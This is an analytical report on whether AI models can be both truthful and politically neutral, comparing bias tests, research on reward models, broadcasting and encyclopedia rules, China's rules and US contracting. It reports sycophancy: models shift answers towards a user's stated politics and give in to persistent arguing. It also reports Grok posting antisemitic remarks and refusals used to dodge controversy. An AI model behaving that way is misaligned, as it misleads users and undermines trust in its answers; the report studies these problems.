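Gemini ranks first in Forum's test and last in Vetto's, while Grok ranks last in Forum's and first in Vetto's. These results are compatible because a model can give a balanced first answer and then give in to a user who keeps arguing, while another can hold firmly to a one-sided first answer. An agency that wants briefings should care more about whether the first answer is balanced. One that runs a public chatbot also needs a model that doesn't give in when users keep arguing.

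The direction of Grok's lean is more puzzling. Its failures leaned right in Forum's test, but in the Post's test it gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. Forum used 3,135 prompts and judged, among other things, whether an answer accepted a loaded premise. The Post used about 30 questions and recorded which side's arguments the model included within 30 words. The definitions, prompts and graders all differed, so nobody can tell from the published totals which difference caused the disagreement. To find out, someone would have to apply both sets of rules to the same answers.

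Forum's ratios also need careful reading because they cover only answers that failed. If every failure had leaned left or right, left-leaning answers would have made up about 16.5% of all Claude's answers and 14.1% of Gemini's, a much smaller gap than the one between their ratios of 12.7 to 1 and 4.9 to 1.

GPT-5.5 was third on neutrality in Forum's tests but easily first on accuracy, with no false claims in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok. These shares partly reflect length, because an answer with more claims is more likely to contain a false one. Claude had a slightly higher rate of false claims than Grok (4.30% against 3.62%) but made fewer claims per answer. A buyer choosing among the four models would pick GPT-5.5 for truthfulness but Gemini or Claude for neutrality.

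The tests of ordinary answers partly agree. Google's models ranked first in Anthropic's paired prompts, the Post's count and, narrowly, Forum's flowchart, and people of both parties had perceived them as the most neutral in the earlier survey of slant. OpenAI's models did worse than Google's in all four. The tests covered different model versions, but they also used different definitions and graders, so it is unlikely that any one test produced the pattern. Douglas calls this kind of agreement convergent objectivity, and it is better evidence than any single score. OpenAI's own test could not have revealed the gap because the company published results only for its own models.

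## Can a model be both truthful and neutral?

Executive Order 14319 requires models to be both truthful and neutral, but does not specify which matters more when the two conflict. Whether they conflict depends on the question and on the kind of neutrality an agency has in mind.

### Where the requirements conflict

On a question of values, such as whether the death penalty is wrong, a model can usually be both truthful and neutral by describing each side's case accurately and recommending neither. The same is true of a factual question on which the evidence is evenly divided, because an accurate answer reports the division.

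A model cannot be both fully accurate and neutral in effect when the evidence favours one party. Suppose two parties each make 50 factual claims during a campaign, and 40 of the first party's are true but only 30 of the second's. A model that judges all 100 correctly will reject 10 claims from the first party and 20 from the second. To reject equal numbers from each, it would have to make at least 10 mistakes, for example by rejecting five true claims from the first party and accepting five false ones from the second.

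A truthful model can still be neutral in procedure if it requires equally strong evidence from both parties. A tester could check this by comparing error rates instead of rejection rates. If the model misjudges 5% of each party's true claims and 5% of each party's false ones, neither party has much reason to complain, although the model will reject the second party's claims nearly twice as often. The order's ban on manipulating answers "in favor of ideological dogmas" fits this reading fairly well. But an official who noticed only the rejections could easily decide that the model is not a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool.

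In practice, a more truthful model may also be more even-handed. *Polistemics* (2026) tested models as sources of political information and found that under normal conditions they scored between 94% and 99% for every German party. The gaps between parties grew when information was missing, vague or contradictory. When it was missing, Alibaba's Qwen scored 28 points lower for Die Linke, a left-wing party, than for the others. Most of these gaps came from models misjudging uncertainty and using information unfaithfully, and few came from partiality.

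### An even-handed rule with uneven results

Social media companies faced a similar problem earlier, when conservatives accused them of enforcing their rules unfairly. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 presidential election. Twitter was 4.4 times as likely to suspend a pro-Trump user as a pro-Biden one, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. The pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to untrustworthy news sites, so a rule against such links would have affected them more even if Twitter had ignored politics.

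One objection is that "untrustworthy" may just mean "disliked by left-leaning experts". Mosleh and colleagues therefore used ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and the difference remained. It also remained when only Republicans rated the sites. This is the most convincing result, because those raters had no partisan reason to mark down sites popular with their own side. Data from 16 countries between 2016 and 2023 showed similar patterns. However, ordinary people may distrust a site because they have never heard of it, and a low rating for a whole site also counts against its accurate articles.

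MIT Sloan (2024) concludes that the unequal suspensions are not evidence of biased policies. But Twitter could have been biased against users who also shared more bad links, so the suspensions are not evidence of fair policies either.

The same reasoning applies to language models, although the study did not test them. Correcting one party more often does not by itself show that a model is biased. But the study gives no reason to assume that a model's political lean comes from its accuracy, which would not explain why a model keeps recommending left-wing policies when it isn't correcting anyone's claims.

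*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) found the same imbalance in Community Notes, where a note needs support from people who usually disagree. *@Grok Is This True?* examined about 1.67 million requests in which X users asked the chatbots Grok or Perplexity to check a post. Both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

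These posts were not a random sample, because users of both parties were more likely to ask about Republicans' posts. The chatbots' verdicts were also unreliable. On posts that both Grok and Perplexity had checked, they agreed 52.6% of the time and gave opposite verdicts 13.6% of the time. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. The imbalance could therefore reflect real differences in the posts' accuracy, the chatbots' mistakes or both. To separate these, we would need to know how often the chatbots erred on each party's posts, and 100 posts are too few to estimate that well.

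### Does training on facts create a lean?

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether training on plain facts gives a model a political lean. They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring ones.

Three existing reward models, trained on human preferences, all gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements. But people may prefer an answer because it is polite or cautious, so Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models on truth alone. They took three sizes of Pythia, an open model, and taught each to score true statements above false ones, using one of four datasets at a time:

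| Dataset | Content | Political share |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | About 2% |
| FEVER | Claims based on Wikipedia | Under 1% |
| SciQ | Science questions | Under 1% |
| Generated facts | 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods, written by GPT-4 and Gemini | Under 1% |

They found the political items with a keyword search and a manual check, used a language model to confirm that there were few, and removed them before training. For example, they removed 35 questions about climate change from SciQ.

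The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-leaning statements got the higher average score. Larger models usually leaned further left.

The lean varied a lot by topic. The table combines the overall lean in Fulay and colleagues' analysis with the adjustment for each topic. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher.

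| Topic | Lean after training on facts |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

The results by topic do not fit very well with the explanation that models lean left because the facts favour the left. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, thinks this explanation likely, because the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate agrees with the liberal position. But the lean on climate change was less than a third of the lean on labour unions, where no comparable consensus exists. The models also leaned left on whether LGBTQ+ people should have particular rights, which science cannot settle.

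Another possibility is that the models learned to respond to style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a reward model might learn to penalize the words themselves. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simpler program that uses only runs of up to three words. It showed the same political lean as the reward models on the generated facts, so style may explain that dataset, but it did not match them on the other three.

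The test statements may also be part of the problem, because GPT-3.5 wrote both sides. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for equal rights for LGBTQ+ people, while the right-leaning one includes the claim that LGBTQ+ rights "undermine traditional values". The first sounds like a legal principle and the second like an attack. Another model classified the statements and gave the left-leaning ones an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only 0.65 of being conservative.

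The lean could also come from pretraining on web text, which Ceron and colleagues found to contain more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) attributes value biases in reward models in general to this stage of training.

Finally, further training of any kind may change a model's political scores. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, trained four small chat models on political or neutral text. The neutral text changed their scores significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons and the political text in 24. This cannot explain why nearly all of Fulay and colleagues' models leaned the same way, since the comparisons counted changes in either direction. But it does show that their study needs another control, which is to train the same reward models on a task unrelated to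 truth, such as preferring longer sentences, and see whether they also lean left. Without that control, we can't tell whether training for truth produces more lean than training for other goals.

None of these later studies repeats the original experiment, and they only partly support its findings. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used a German voting-advice quiz and also found a stronger left lean in larger models, but Kamal and colleagues cite earlier work in which size made little difference. The finding that political lean varies by topic looks more secure. Stray and colleagues found that on a few issues, most models' default answers pleased conservatives more than liberals.

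### Must an honest model lean left?

Hagendorff makes a much stronger claim than Fulay and colleagues: that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. Honesty does push a model left in some cases. A model that gave climate denial as much weight as climate science would look more neutral but be less honest. But honesty would guarantee a left lean only if the facts favoured the left overall, and they don't always. Most economists, for example, think that rent control reduces the supply of housing.

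On harmlessness, Hagendorff points out that developers train models to avoid harm and unfairness, while values that matter more to conservatives, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity, hardly appear in their guidelines. If so, much of the lean comes from priorities that developers chose and that truthfulness did not require. This supports the government's complaint about "top-down" bias. Hagendorff thinks the developers chose well, but an official could accept this description and still disagree with that judgement.

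Models' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, and changed only how the user introduced themselves:

| Who is asking | Share of answers closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
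| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

If a commitment to truth produced the lean, the lean should not reverse when a user mentions a party. But these are mostly questions of opinion, so a model can change its answer without stating anything false. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. When the user gave no identity, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. Part of the measured lean therefore seems to come from the models tailoring their answers to suit an assumed questioner, whom they usually described as a researcher or pollster.

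A model that changes its factual answers depending on the political views a user mentions would be neither truthful nor neutral. An agency should therefore repeat its tests with users who mention different views.

### Have technical efforts worked?

In July 2025, a technical effort to contain bias in Grok failed conspicuously. About two weeks later, Mittelsteadt wrote for the Cato Institute that such efforts had yet to work.

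Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and over the July 4 weekend xAI updated Grok's instructions, according to PolitiFact. Besides the line about biased media viewpoints that Fortune reported, the update included an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were "well substantiated", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness the same day.

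xAI later gave a somewhat different explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the company blamed a code update on the night of July 7, which had added outdated instructions for 16 hours. These led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder. Outsiders cannot tell which instruction did the most damage. But the instruction to substantiate claims clearly did not keep Grok's answers truthful, and an attempt to correct one perceived bias ended in something far worse.

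The episode is weaker evidence that no approach can work, because xAI was trying to stop Grok from deferring to the media, which is different from training it to treat both sides alike and measuring the result.

Whether a model counts as neutral also depends on the measure. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, judges classified 20.4% of Grok's answers as liberal and 13.4% as conservative, a net liberal lean of 7.0 points. GPT's net lean was almost the same, at 6.3 points, but 80.8% of its answers were rated neutral, compared with 66.2% of Grok's. A developer could bring the net figure to zero just by adding right-leaning answers to balance the left-leaning ones.

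*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence against Mittelsteadt's claim. The researchers looked for bias that shows only when one compares answers. GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered narrower criticisms.

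Their method trains a model on about 1,000 prompts. Half are requests to describe how good or bad something is, and an AI judge rewards direct, substantial answers whichever side they help. The other half are plain questions about a topic. For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. The judge then places the trained model's answer on a scale between the two and gives the highest reward at the midpoint.

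A model could easily reach the midpoint by saying nothing of substance. To prevent this, the judge also rates how helpful the answer is, and the method multiplies the two scores:

| Type of answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantial | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted but substantial | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted but substantial | 1 | 3 | 3 |
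| Balanced but unusable | 4 | 0 | 0 |

An evasive answer thus earns less than a useful one with a slight slant, and a useless answer earns nothing however balanced it is.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and tested it on 1,000 pairs of requests about subjects such as socialism and capitalism. For comparison, they used Claude Opus 4.7 without extra training and gave it the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic uses in its own app.

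| Measure | Qwen before training | Qwen after training | Claude without instructions | Claude with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even framing ("sentiment consistency") | 20.9% | 61.5% | 39.3% | 50.8% |
| Helpfulness ("helpfulness consistency") | 51.6% | 95.1% | 64.3% | 52.4% |

The instructions made Claude's framing more even but its answers less helpful by about the same amount. Training made Qwen's framing more even and its answers more helpful. Qwen's score on Anthropic's paired prompts rose from 82% to 98%, and its refusals on them fell from 4% to none. Its framing also improved when scored by three other judges from different developers, although their scores for the trained model ranged from 45.2% to 59.8%.

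These results refute the claim that no technical effort has worked, at least for uneven framing and unequal help in single answers, but the improvement is partial. A model with a slight bias in every pair would score 50% for framing, so 61.5% is still far from even. When Qwen had to choose between policies, its score moved towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0, but stayed on the left of a scale that puts Joe Biden at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Phan and colleagues did not test long conversations, in which a user might gradually reveal their politics.

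Commercial models have not improved steadily on these measures either. GPT-5 scored better than the later GPT-5.5 on both, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored much better than Grok 4.3.

The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading, because the score averages all answers. A model that helped one side fully and refused the other would get 50%, the same as a model that half-helped both. The judge also counts extended caveats and lists of pros and cons as faults when a user asked for one side. That makes sense for a persuasive essay, but a government analyst who asks how bad a policy is may want the caveats.

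Neither measure checks an answer's evidence against a source, so an invented statistic could raise the helpfulness score. A training method that rewards the midpoint between two slanted answers could also make a model less accurate where the evidence favours one side. Phan and colleagues try to prevent this by including false balance in the judge's list of faults, and they say the method leaves consensus positions alone. But one of their test pairs compares veganism with the carnivore diet. The evidence for one diet may well be stronger, and a judge looking for equal treatment could mistake answers that accurately reflect this for biased ones. A buyer could detect a loss of accuracy by checking the model's factual claims before and after training, separately for claims that favour each side.

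## How have broadcasters, encyclopedias and other regulators written such rules?

Regulators and editors had to enforce balance and accuracy long before people began testing chatbots for them. Some of their rules have been in force for decades, some failed, and some lost their strictest wording before taking effect.

### The Fairness Doctrine

From 1949 to 1987, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, enforced the Fairness Doctrine. The doctrine required stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to give opposing views a fair hearing when they did. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that a station had to produce the programme itself if it could find no willing speaker for the other side.

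The FCC judged fairness doctrine complaints one at a time. In 1969 the U.S. Supreme Court said the doctrine's content had been "defined in a long series of FCC rulings in particular cases". The FCC had also turned two parts of it, on personal attacks and political editorials, into formal regulations in 1967.

The best-known case began in 1964, when a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast an attack by the Reverend Billy James Hargis on the journalist Fred Cook. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ruled for Cook. The station argued that the fairness doctrine violated the First Amendment, but the Supreme Court upheld it in June 1969, mainly because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. According to the ABA Journal, a station had to give the target of a personal attack a copy of what it had broadcast and a free opportunity to respond.

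The broadcasters also complained that the rules were too vague to follow. The Court answered that earlier rulings had made them more precise, and that the order to give Cook airtime was not vague. So a loosely worded standard can become more precise as cases accumulate, although those who lose the first few cases don't benefit from that precision.

The Court added that it might reconsider if the doctrine reduced coverage. In 1985, the FCC concluded that it did, arguing that stations were avoiding controversial subjects because a complaint was expensive to fight and might endanger their licence. The FCC also thought that the growth of cable and new stations had weakened the argument from scarcity, and that officials should not be judging which viewpoints needed an answer. Much of the evidence for the effect on coverage came from broadcasters, who wanted the doctrine abolished. In 1987, the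 FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine in a case about a Syracuse television station that had run advertisements for a nuclear power plant.

Broadcasters who avoided controversy breached their duty to cover important issues, but the FCC hardly ever enforced that duty. One exception was its 1976 ruling against a West Virginia station that had ignored strip mining, a major local issue. A language model can avoid a subject by refusing to answer. A rule that punishes slanted answers but tolerates refusals would give vendors the same incentive to avoid controversy that the FCC thought it had given broadcasters.

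### "Due" impartiality in Britain

British law has required "due impartiality" from commercial television since 1954. The communications regulator, Ofcom, now enforces the requirement through its Broadcasting Code. The code defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme". In a 2023 letter to the Daily Telegraph, Ofcom said the rule does not mean "strictly impartial" or "neutral", and does not require equal airtime.

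Under Ofcom's (2025) guidance, what is "due" depends on the subject, the type of programme and channel, what the audience probably expects, and how clearly the broadcaster has signalled its approach. A phone-in with an opinionated host therefore has more freedom than an evening news bulletin. The UK Parliament's *Broadcasting Act 1990* required the regulator's code to state that broadcasters need not be neutral on everything or show "detachment from fundamental democratic principles". Parliament thus wrote into law part of what Hallin called the sphere of consensus, where journalists may endorse shared values, instead of leaving each editor to define it.

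One case tested whether a channel can be one-sided if other channels lean the other way. In 2018, Ofcom found that several programmes on RT, the Russian state-funded channel, had breached its impartiality rule, mostly in covering the war in Syria and the Salisbury nerve-agent poisoning. RT challenged the decision, arguing that the rest of the British media already gave the opposing view. The High Court dismissed the challenge, as the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys reports, and so did the Court of Appeal in a judgment by Vos (2021). The law firm Wiggin explains that a broadcaster may balance its coverage across linked programmes on the same subject, but that nothing expressly requires Ofcom to consider unlinked ones. For broadcasters, this rules out much of what Fisher and colleagues call neutrality through diversity.

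A more recent ruling concerned whether disagreement within one party counts as balance. In March 2023, two Conservative members of parliament interviewed the Conservative finance minister, Jeremy Hunt, on GB News shortly before his budget. As Wiggin recounts, the channel argued that the programme was "neither pro nor anti Conservative" and had shown how divided the party was. One presenter had remarked that a left-wing Labour government might have approved of Hunt's policies. Ofcom found a breach that September, because almost all the views came from different strands of Conservative opinion. A grader who measured only the variety of opinions might have passed the programme.

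The rule is still in force, but after seventy years of practice, what counts as a news programme is still open to dispute. In February 2025, the High Court overturned two other Ofcom findings against GB News because Ofcom had applied rules for news programmes to a current affairs show.

### Wikipedia and the weight of sources

Wikipedia has had a "neutral point of view" policy since 2001. It requires articles to present the significant views that reliable sources have published "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". A view gets space in proportion to its prominence in those sources, and a view held by only a tiny minority may get none. This avoids the false balance of giving every view equal space. Volunteer editors apply the policy by arguing on public discussion pages until they reach a rough consensus.

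The policy turns the question "What is neutral?" into "Which sources are reliable?", and the answer can decide the outcome. Suppose 20 academic sources discuss a policy, and 16 of them support it. An article that follows their weight will give supporters about 80% of the space. If editors also accept 20 newspapers and think-tank reports, only five of which support the policy, supporters have 21 of 40 sources and the topic looks almost evenly divided. (Editors rarely count so literally, but the effect is the same.)

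Much of the argument about bias on Wikipedia is therefore about its sources. In February 2017, editors decided that articles should not normally cite the Daily Mail, a right-leaning British newspaper, because it was generally unreliable and had a reputation for poor fact-checking and fabrication. Critics see a political slant in the resulting list of discouraged sources. A defender can answer that the editors objected to the paper's errors, which anyone can check.

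Even Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, cannot settle such a dispute. In November 2025, he complained that the article "Gaza genocide" stated a contested claim in Wikipedia's own voice, and he suggested an opening that mentioned both the governments that accepted the charge and those that rejected it. Many editors replied that the article followed the weight of the scholarship. The two sides disagreed about whether a government's denial should count alongside genocide scholars' work, a question the policy does not directly address.

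Making the dispute about sources can still help. Forum AI's experts agreed more closely when classifying types of sources than when judging whether answers were neutral.

### China's 2023 rules for generated content

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and a final version that July. The final version took effect in August 2023. The main changes were these:

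| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | It must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to increase these qualities |
| Correcting violations | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must correct the problem, with no three-month deadline |
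| Political values | Content must reflect core socialist values | Providers must uphold core socialist values |

China's draft rules required generated content to be true, and no provider could have complied because every language model makes mistakes. The final rules instead require companies to make an effort to reduce errors, which a regulator can check by asking what they did. But the final rules still prohibit "false and harmful" information, and the requirements for political loyalty in generated content hardly changed.

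The Hangzhou Internet Court applied the softer standard in a case that Chinese media reported in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user false information about a university campus and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court rejected the user's claim for compensation. It held that the company had no duty to guarantee accurate answers and had taken reasonable steps, including warnings.

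A 2024 technical standard set numerical thresholds for the political requirements. Testers sample at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90% must be free of prohibited content. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The limit on unnecessary refusals addresses the problem that the FCC largely left alone.

Some Chinese tests measure factual knowledge and political doctrine together. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes C-Eval, a collection of exam questions with a section on "Ideological and Moral Cultivation", a compulsory university subject. The section covers Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought. The reference answer to questions about Hong Kong's "high degree of autonomy" follows current official legal thinking. Multiple-choice grading is almost perfectly reliable, and vendors can know the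 answers in advance, but the test treats one side's view as correct.

### Testing DeepSeek for a government's narratives

In September 2025, the United States government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that the questions came from a dataset of "politically sensitive questions".

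CAISI compared the models' answers with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, whereas an ordinary test of factual accuracy compares them with correct answers. When CAISI later tested Kimi K2, another Chinese model, NIST reported a "CCP alignment score", the share of those talking points with which a model's answers aligned. A lower score is better, so the talking points are examples of what a model should not write.

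This makes grading simpler, because a judge only has to recognise a talking point. It is harder to establish beforehand that each talking point is inaccurate or misleading. Some are clearly false, such as the denial that soldiers killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, which overwhelming evidence contradicts. But governments also use true statements to mislead. China has lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, and a model that mentioned this in reply to a question about detention camps in Xinjiang would be accurate but evasive. Whether mentioning it counts as echoing a talking point depends on the question the model was asked.

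The ratio also sounds more dramatic than the rates. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one dataset, DeepSeek's V3.1 aligned with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. Most of its answers in both languages did not, even though the subjects were chosen for their sensitivity.

Independent research supports the general finding. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) put 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news to DeepSeek-R1 and an OpenAI model, in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. GPT-4o and human annotators assessed the 7,200 answers. DeepSeek-R1's answers showed more propaganda than the OpenAI model's, especially in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China.

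But a low score on CAISI's measure does not make a model neutral. A model that refused every question would score low, and one that repeated the American government's talking points could too. A test of neutrality between the two countries would also need an equally careful list of misleading American narratives.

### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

In December 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14365 gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC missed the March deadline. It released a proposal on July 1, 2026, by a 2–0 vote, and gave the public until July 31 to comment (FTC, 2026). The Federal Register lists the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as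 proposed, with no effective date.

The FTC's proposal relies on an existing ban on deceptive business practices. It assumes that AI companies have led consumers to expect models that try to answer accurately. A company that secretly steers its model towards an ideological aim may therefore be deceiving its customers, even if it does so to comply with a state law. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that ordinary mistakes do not count as deception and that a company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently, though a line "buried in terms of service" may not be enough.

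Suppose a company sells a model that ranks job applicants, and it adjusts the scores to reduce differences between racial groups because it fears liability under state law. Under the FTC's theory, the company could break federal law by advertising the ranking as simply the best candidates in order. It would not be deceiving customers if it clearly told them about the adjustment. Moriarty (2026) points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the FTC's proposal therefore covers what companies claim about their models, not what the models themselves claim. A company could make its chatbot as "woke" as it liked if it disclosed this.

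Whether a product matches its advertising is a narrower and more workable question than whether an answer is objective, and courts have long experience judging it. But the FTC still has to decide what consumers expect when a company has promised nothing specific, and Moriarty doubts that silence is enough to count as deception. In the International Harvester case, the FTC refused to treat a pure omission as deceptive, because almost any omission could then qualify.

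The word "alterations" poses a larger problem because it implies that there is a truthful output to alter. EFF (2026), in a joint comment to the FTC, argued that developers make subjective choices at every stage and that no "unaltered" baseline exists. The State Attorneys General (2026) likewise wrote that models "are not inherently unbiased" and defended efforts to remove unlawful bias. If past managers unfairly rejected qualified women, a hiring model trained on their decisions may underrate women. Adjusting its scores could make them more accurate, but an adjustment could also make accurate scores worse. One has to compare the scores with how well people do the job, because knowing that they were altered does not show whether they became more accurate.

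The FTC's argument for overriding state laws is weak so far. The International Center for Law & Economics knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to obey both the state and the FTC. Colorado, the FTC's main example, had already replaced the law that prompted the complaint. According to McDermott's *Colorado narrows its AI law*, the FTC's proposal would not itself override the new version. The state has agreed not to enforce that version until it finishes writing its regulations and a court rules on a request to block the law.

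### What the lasting rules have in common

Britain's rule and Wikipedia's have both lasted for decades, and both tie neutrality to something specific. Ofcom considers what is appropriate to the subject and audience, while Wikipedia's editors consider what reliable sources have published. Both rules allow some views to receive little or no space, so broadcasters and editors don't have to treat every disagreement as evenly balanced. People can also read earlier decisions and the reasons for them, which makes later decisions easier to predict.

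The Fairness Doctrine also had a regulator and a long series of published rulings, so these are not enough to keep a rule in force. One difference is the penalty for breaking the rule. Ofcom often only records a breach, and a Wikipedia editor whose paragraph fails can rewrite it. An American station feared losing its licence, so its safest response was to avoid controversial subjects. A vendor that might lose a federal contract is closer to the station's position.

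The legal setting also differs, because Britain has no equivalent of the First Amendment and Wikipedia is a private project that can set its own editorial policy. The survival of Ofcom's and Wikipedia's rules is therefore weak evidence that a similar rule would survive in an American court. It also does not prove that the rules produce neutral results, since both organizations still face regular accusations of bias.

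### Where the comparison with a language model fails

All these older rules depend on people noticing faults in public material. Fred Cook could demand time to reply because Hargis had attacked him on the radio. If a chatbot invents similar accusations about someone in a private conversation, that person will probably never find out, and the user may have no reason to doubt them.

Broadcasters also choose their subjects, whereas a chatbot's users choose them, often by asking a loaded question. A broadcaster can balance one programme with another in the same series, but a conservative answer to one chatbot user doesn't balance a progressive answer to another. An editor can fix a Wikipedia article for every later reader, but a developer who retrains a model to correct one answer may change thousands of others.

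The biggest difference is scale. Ofcom can find a breach in a single programme, but no model could meet that standard across a million political answers a day. It would need a permitted failure rate, as in China's technical standard, and a low rate is hard to verify. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is slanted. The chance that a random sample of 3,000 answers contains none of them is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

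so about one such model in 20 would pass with a perfect record and then give 1,000 slanted answers a day.

In one respect, though, a model is easier to judge than a broadcaster. When GB News defended its interview with Hunt, Ofcom could not find out how the same presenters would have treated a Labour minister with the same budget. With a model, a tester can make that comparison within seconds and repeat it a few hundred times.

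## Is the wording precise enough for a government contract?

A tester can show that a model treats two sides differently, but under a contract someone also has to decide whether the difference is a breach and, if so, what the vendor owes. Between December 2025 and October 2026, federal agencies wrote six sets of rules or model contract terms for deciding this. They differ a good deal in what they require of vendors, but much less in how well they explain those requirements.

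### What a contract needs from a criterion

A contract criterion has to separate performance from breach. If a contract requires a lift that carries 1,000 kilograms, an inspector can load it with that weight and see whether it moves. If it doesn't, the buyer notifies the builder in writing, allows time for a repair, and can withhold payment or end the contract if the repair fails.

All of these steps depend on a precise criterion. A vendor can act on a notice that its model wrote weaker essays for supporters of school vouchers in 40 of 200 pairs, but a notice that the model is "ideological" leaves it guessing what to fix.

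It also matters what kind of promise the vendor made:

- Under a duty of result, the vendor promises an outcome. A roofer who promised a watertight roof is in breach if it leaks, however careful the work was.
- Under a duty of effort, the vendor promises to take a certain amount of care. A doctor normally promises competent treatment, so a patient who stays ill has not necessarily suffered a breach.
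- Under a duty to disclose, the vendor promises information, as when the seller of a house has to reveal known damp.

A vague definition of neutrality causes the most trouble when a contract requires neutral answers, because the agency has to judge the model's answers. It causes less trouble when the contract requires only an effort to make the model neutral. The agency then examines how the vendor built and tested the model, and the vendor can show that it ran paired prompts and corrected the faults it found, even if nobody agrees on what a perfectly neutral answer looks like. If the contract requires only that the vendor disclose those test results, the agency checks whether the right documents arrived and hardly needs a definition of neutrality.

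### The budget office asks for documents

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which instructs federal agencies on the president's behalf, published memo M-26-04 on December 11, 2025. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats the two principles almost word for word but leaves out the executive order's example of an ideological dogma, DEI. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that "woke" appears only in the order's title, and that the guidance resembles how the government would treat any high-risk contract.

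OMB did not define "truthful", "objectivity" or "neutral". It listed documents for agencies to request instead. Every vendor has to provide a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. For some uses, an agency may also want:

- the system prompt's instructions for questions on which reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation
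- the kinds of answer that the vendor's filters block
- any changes the vendor made to comply with foreign rules
- the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics
- the model's scores on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones.

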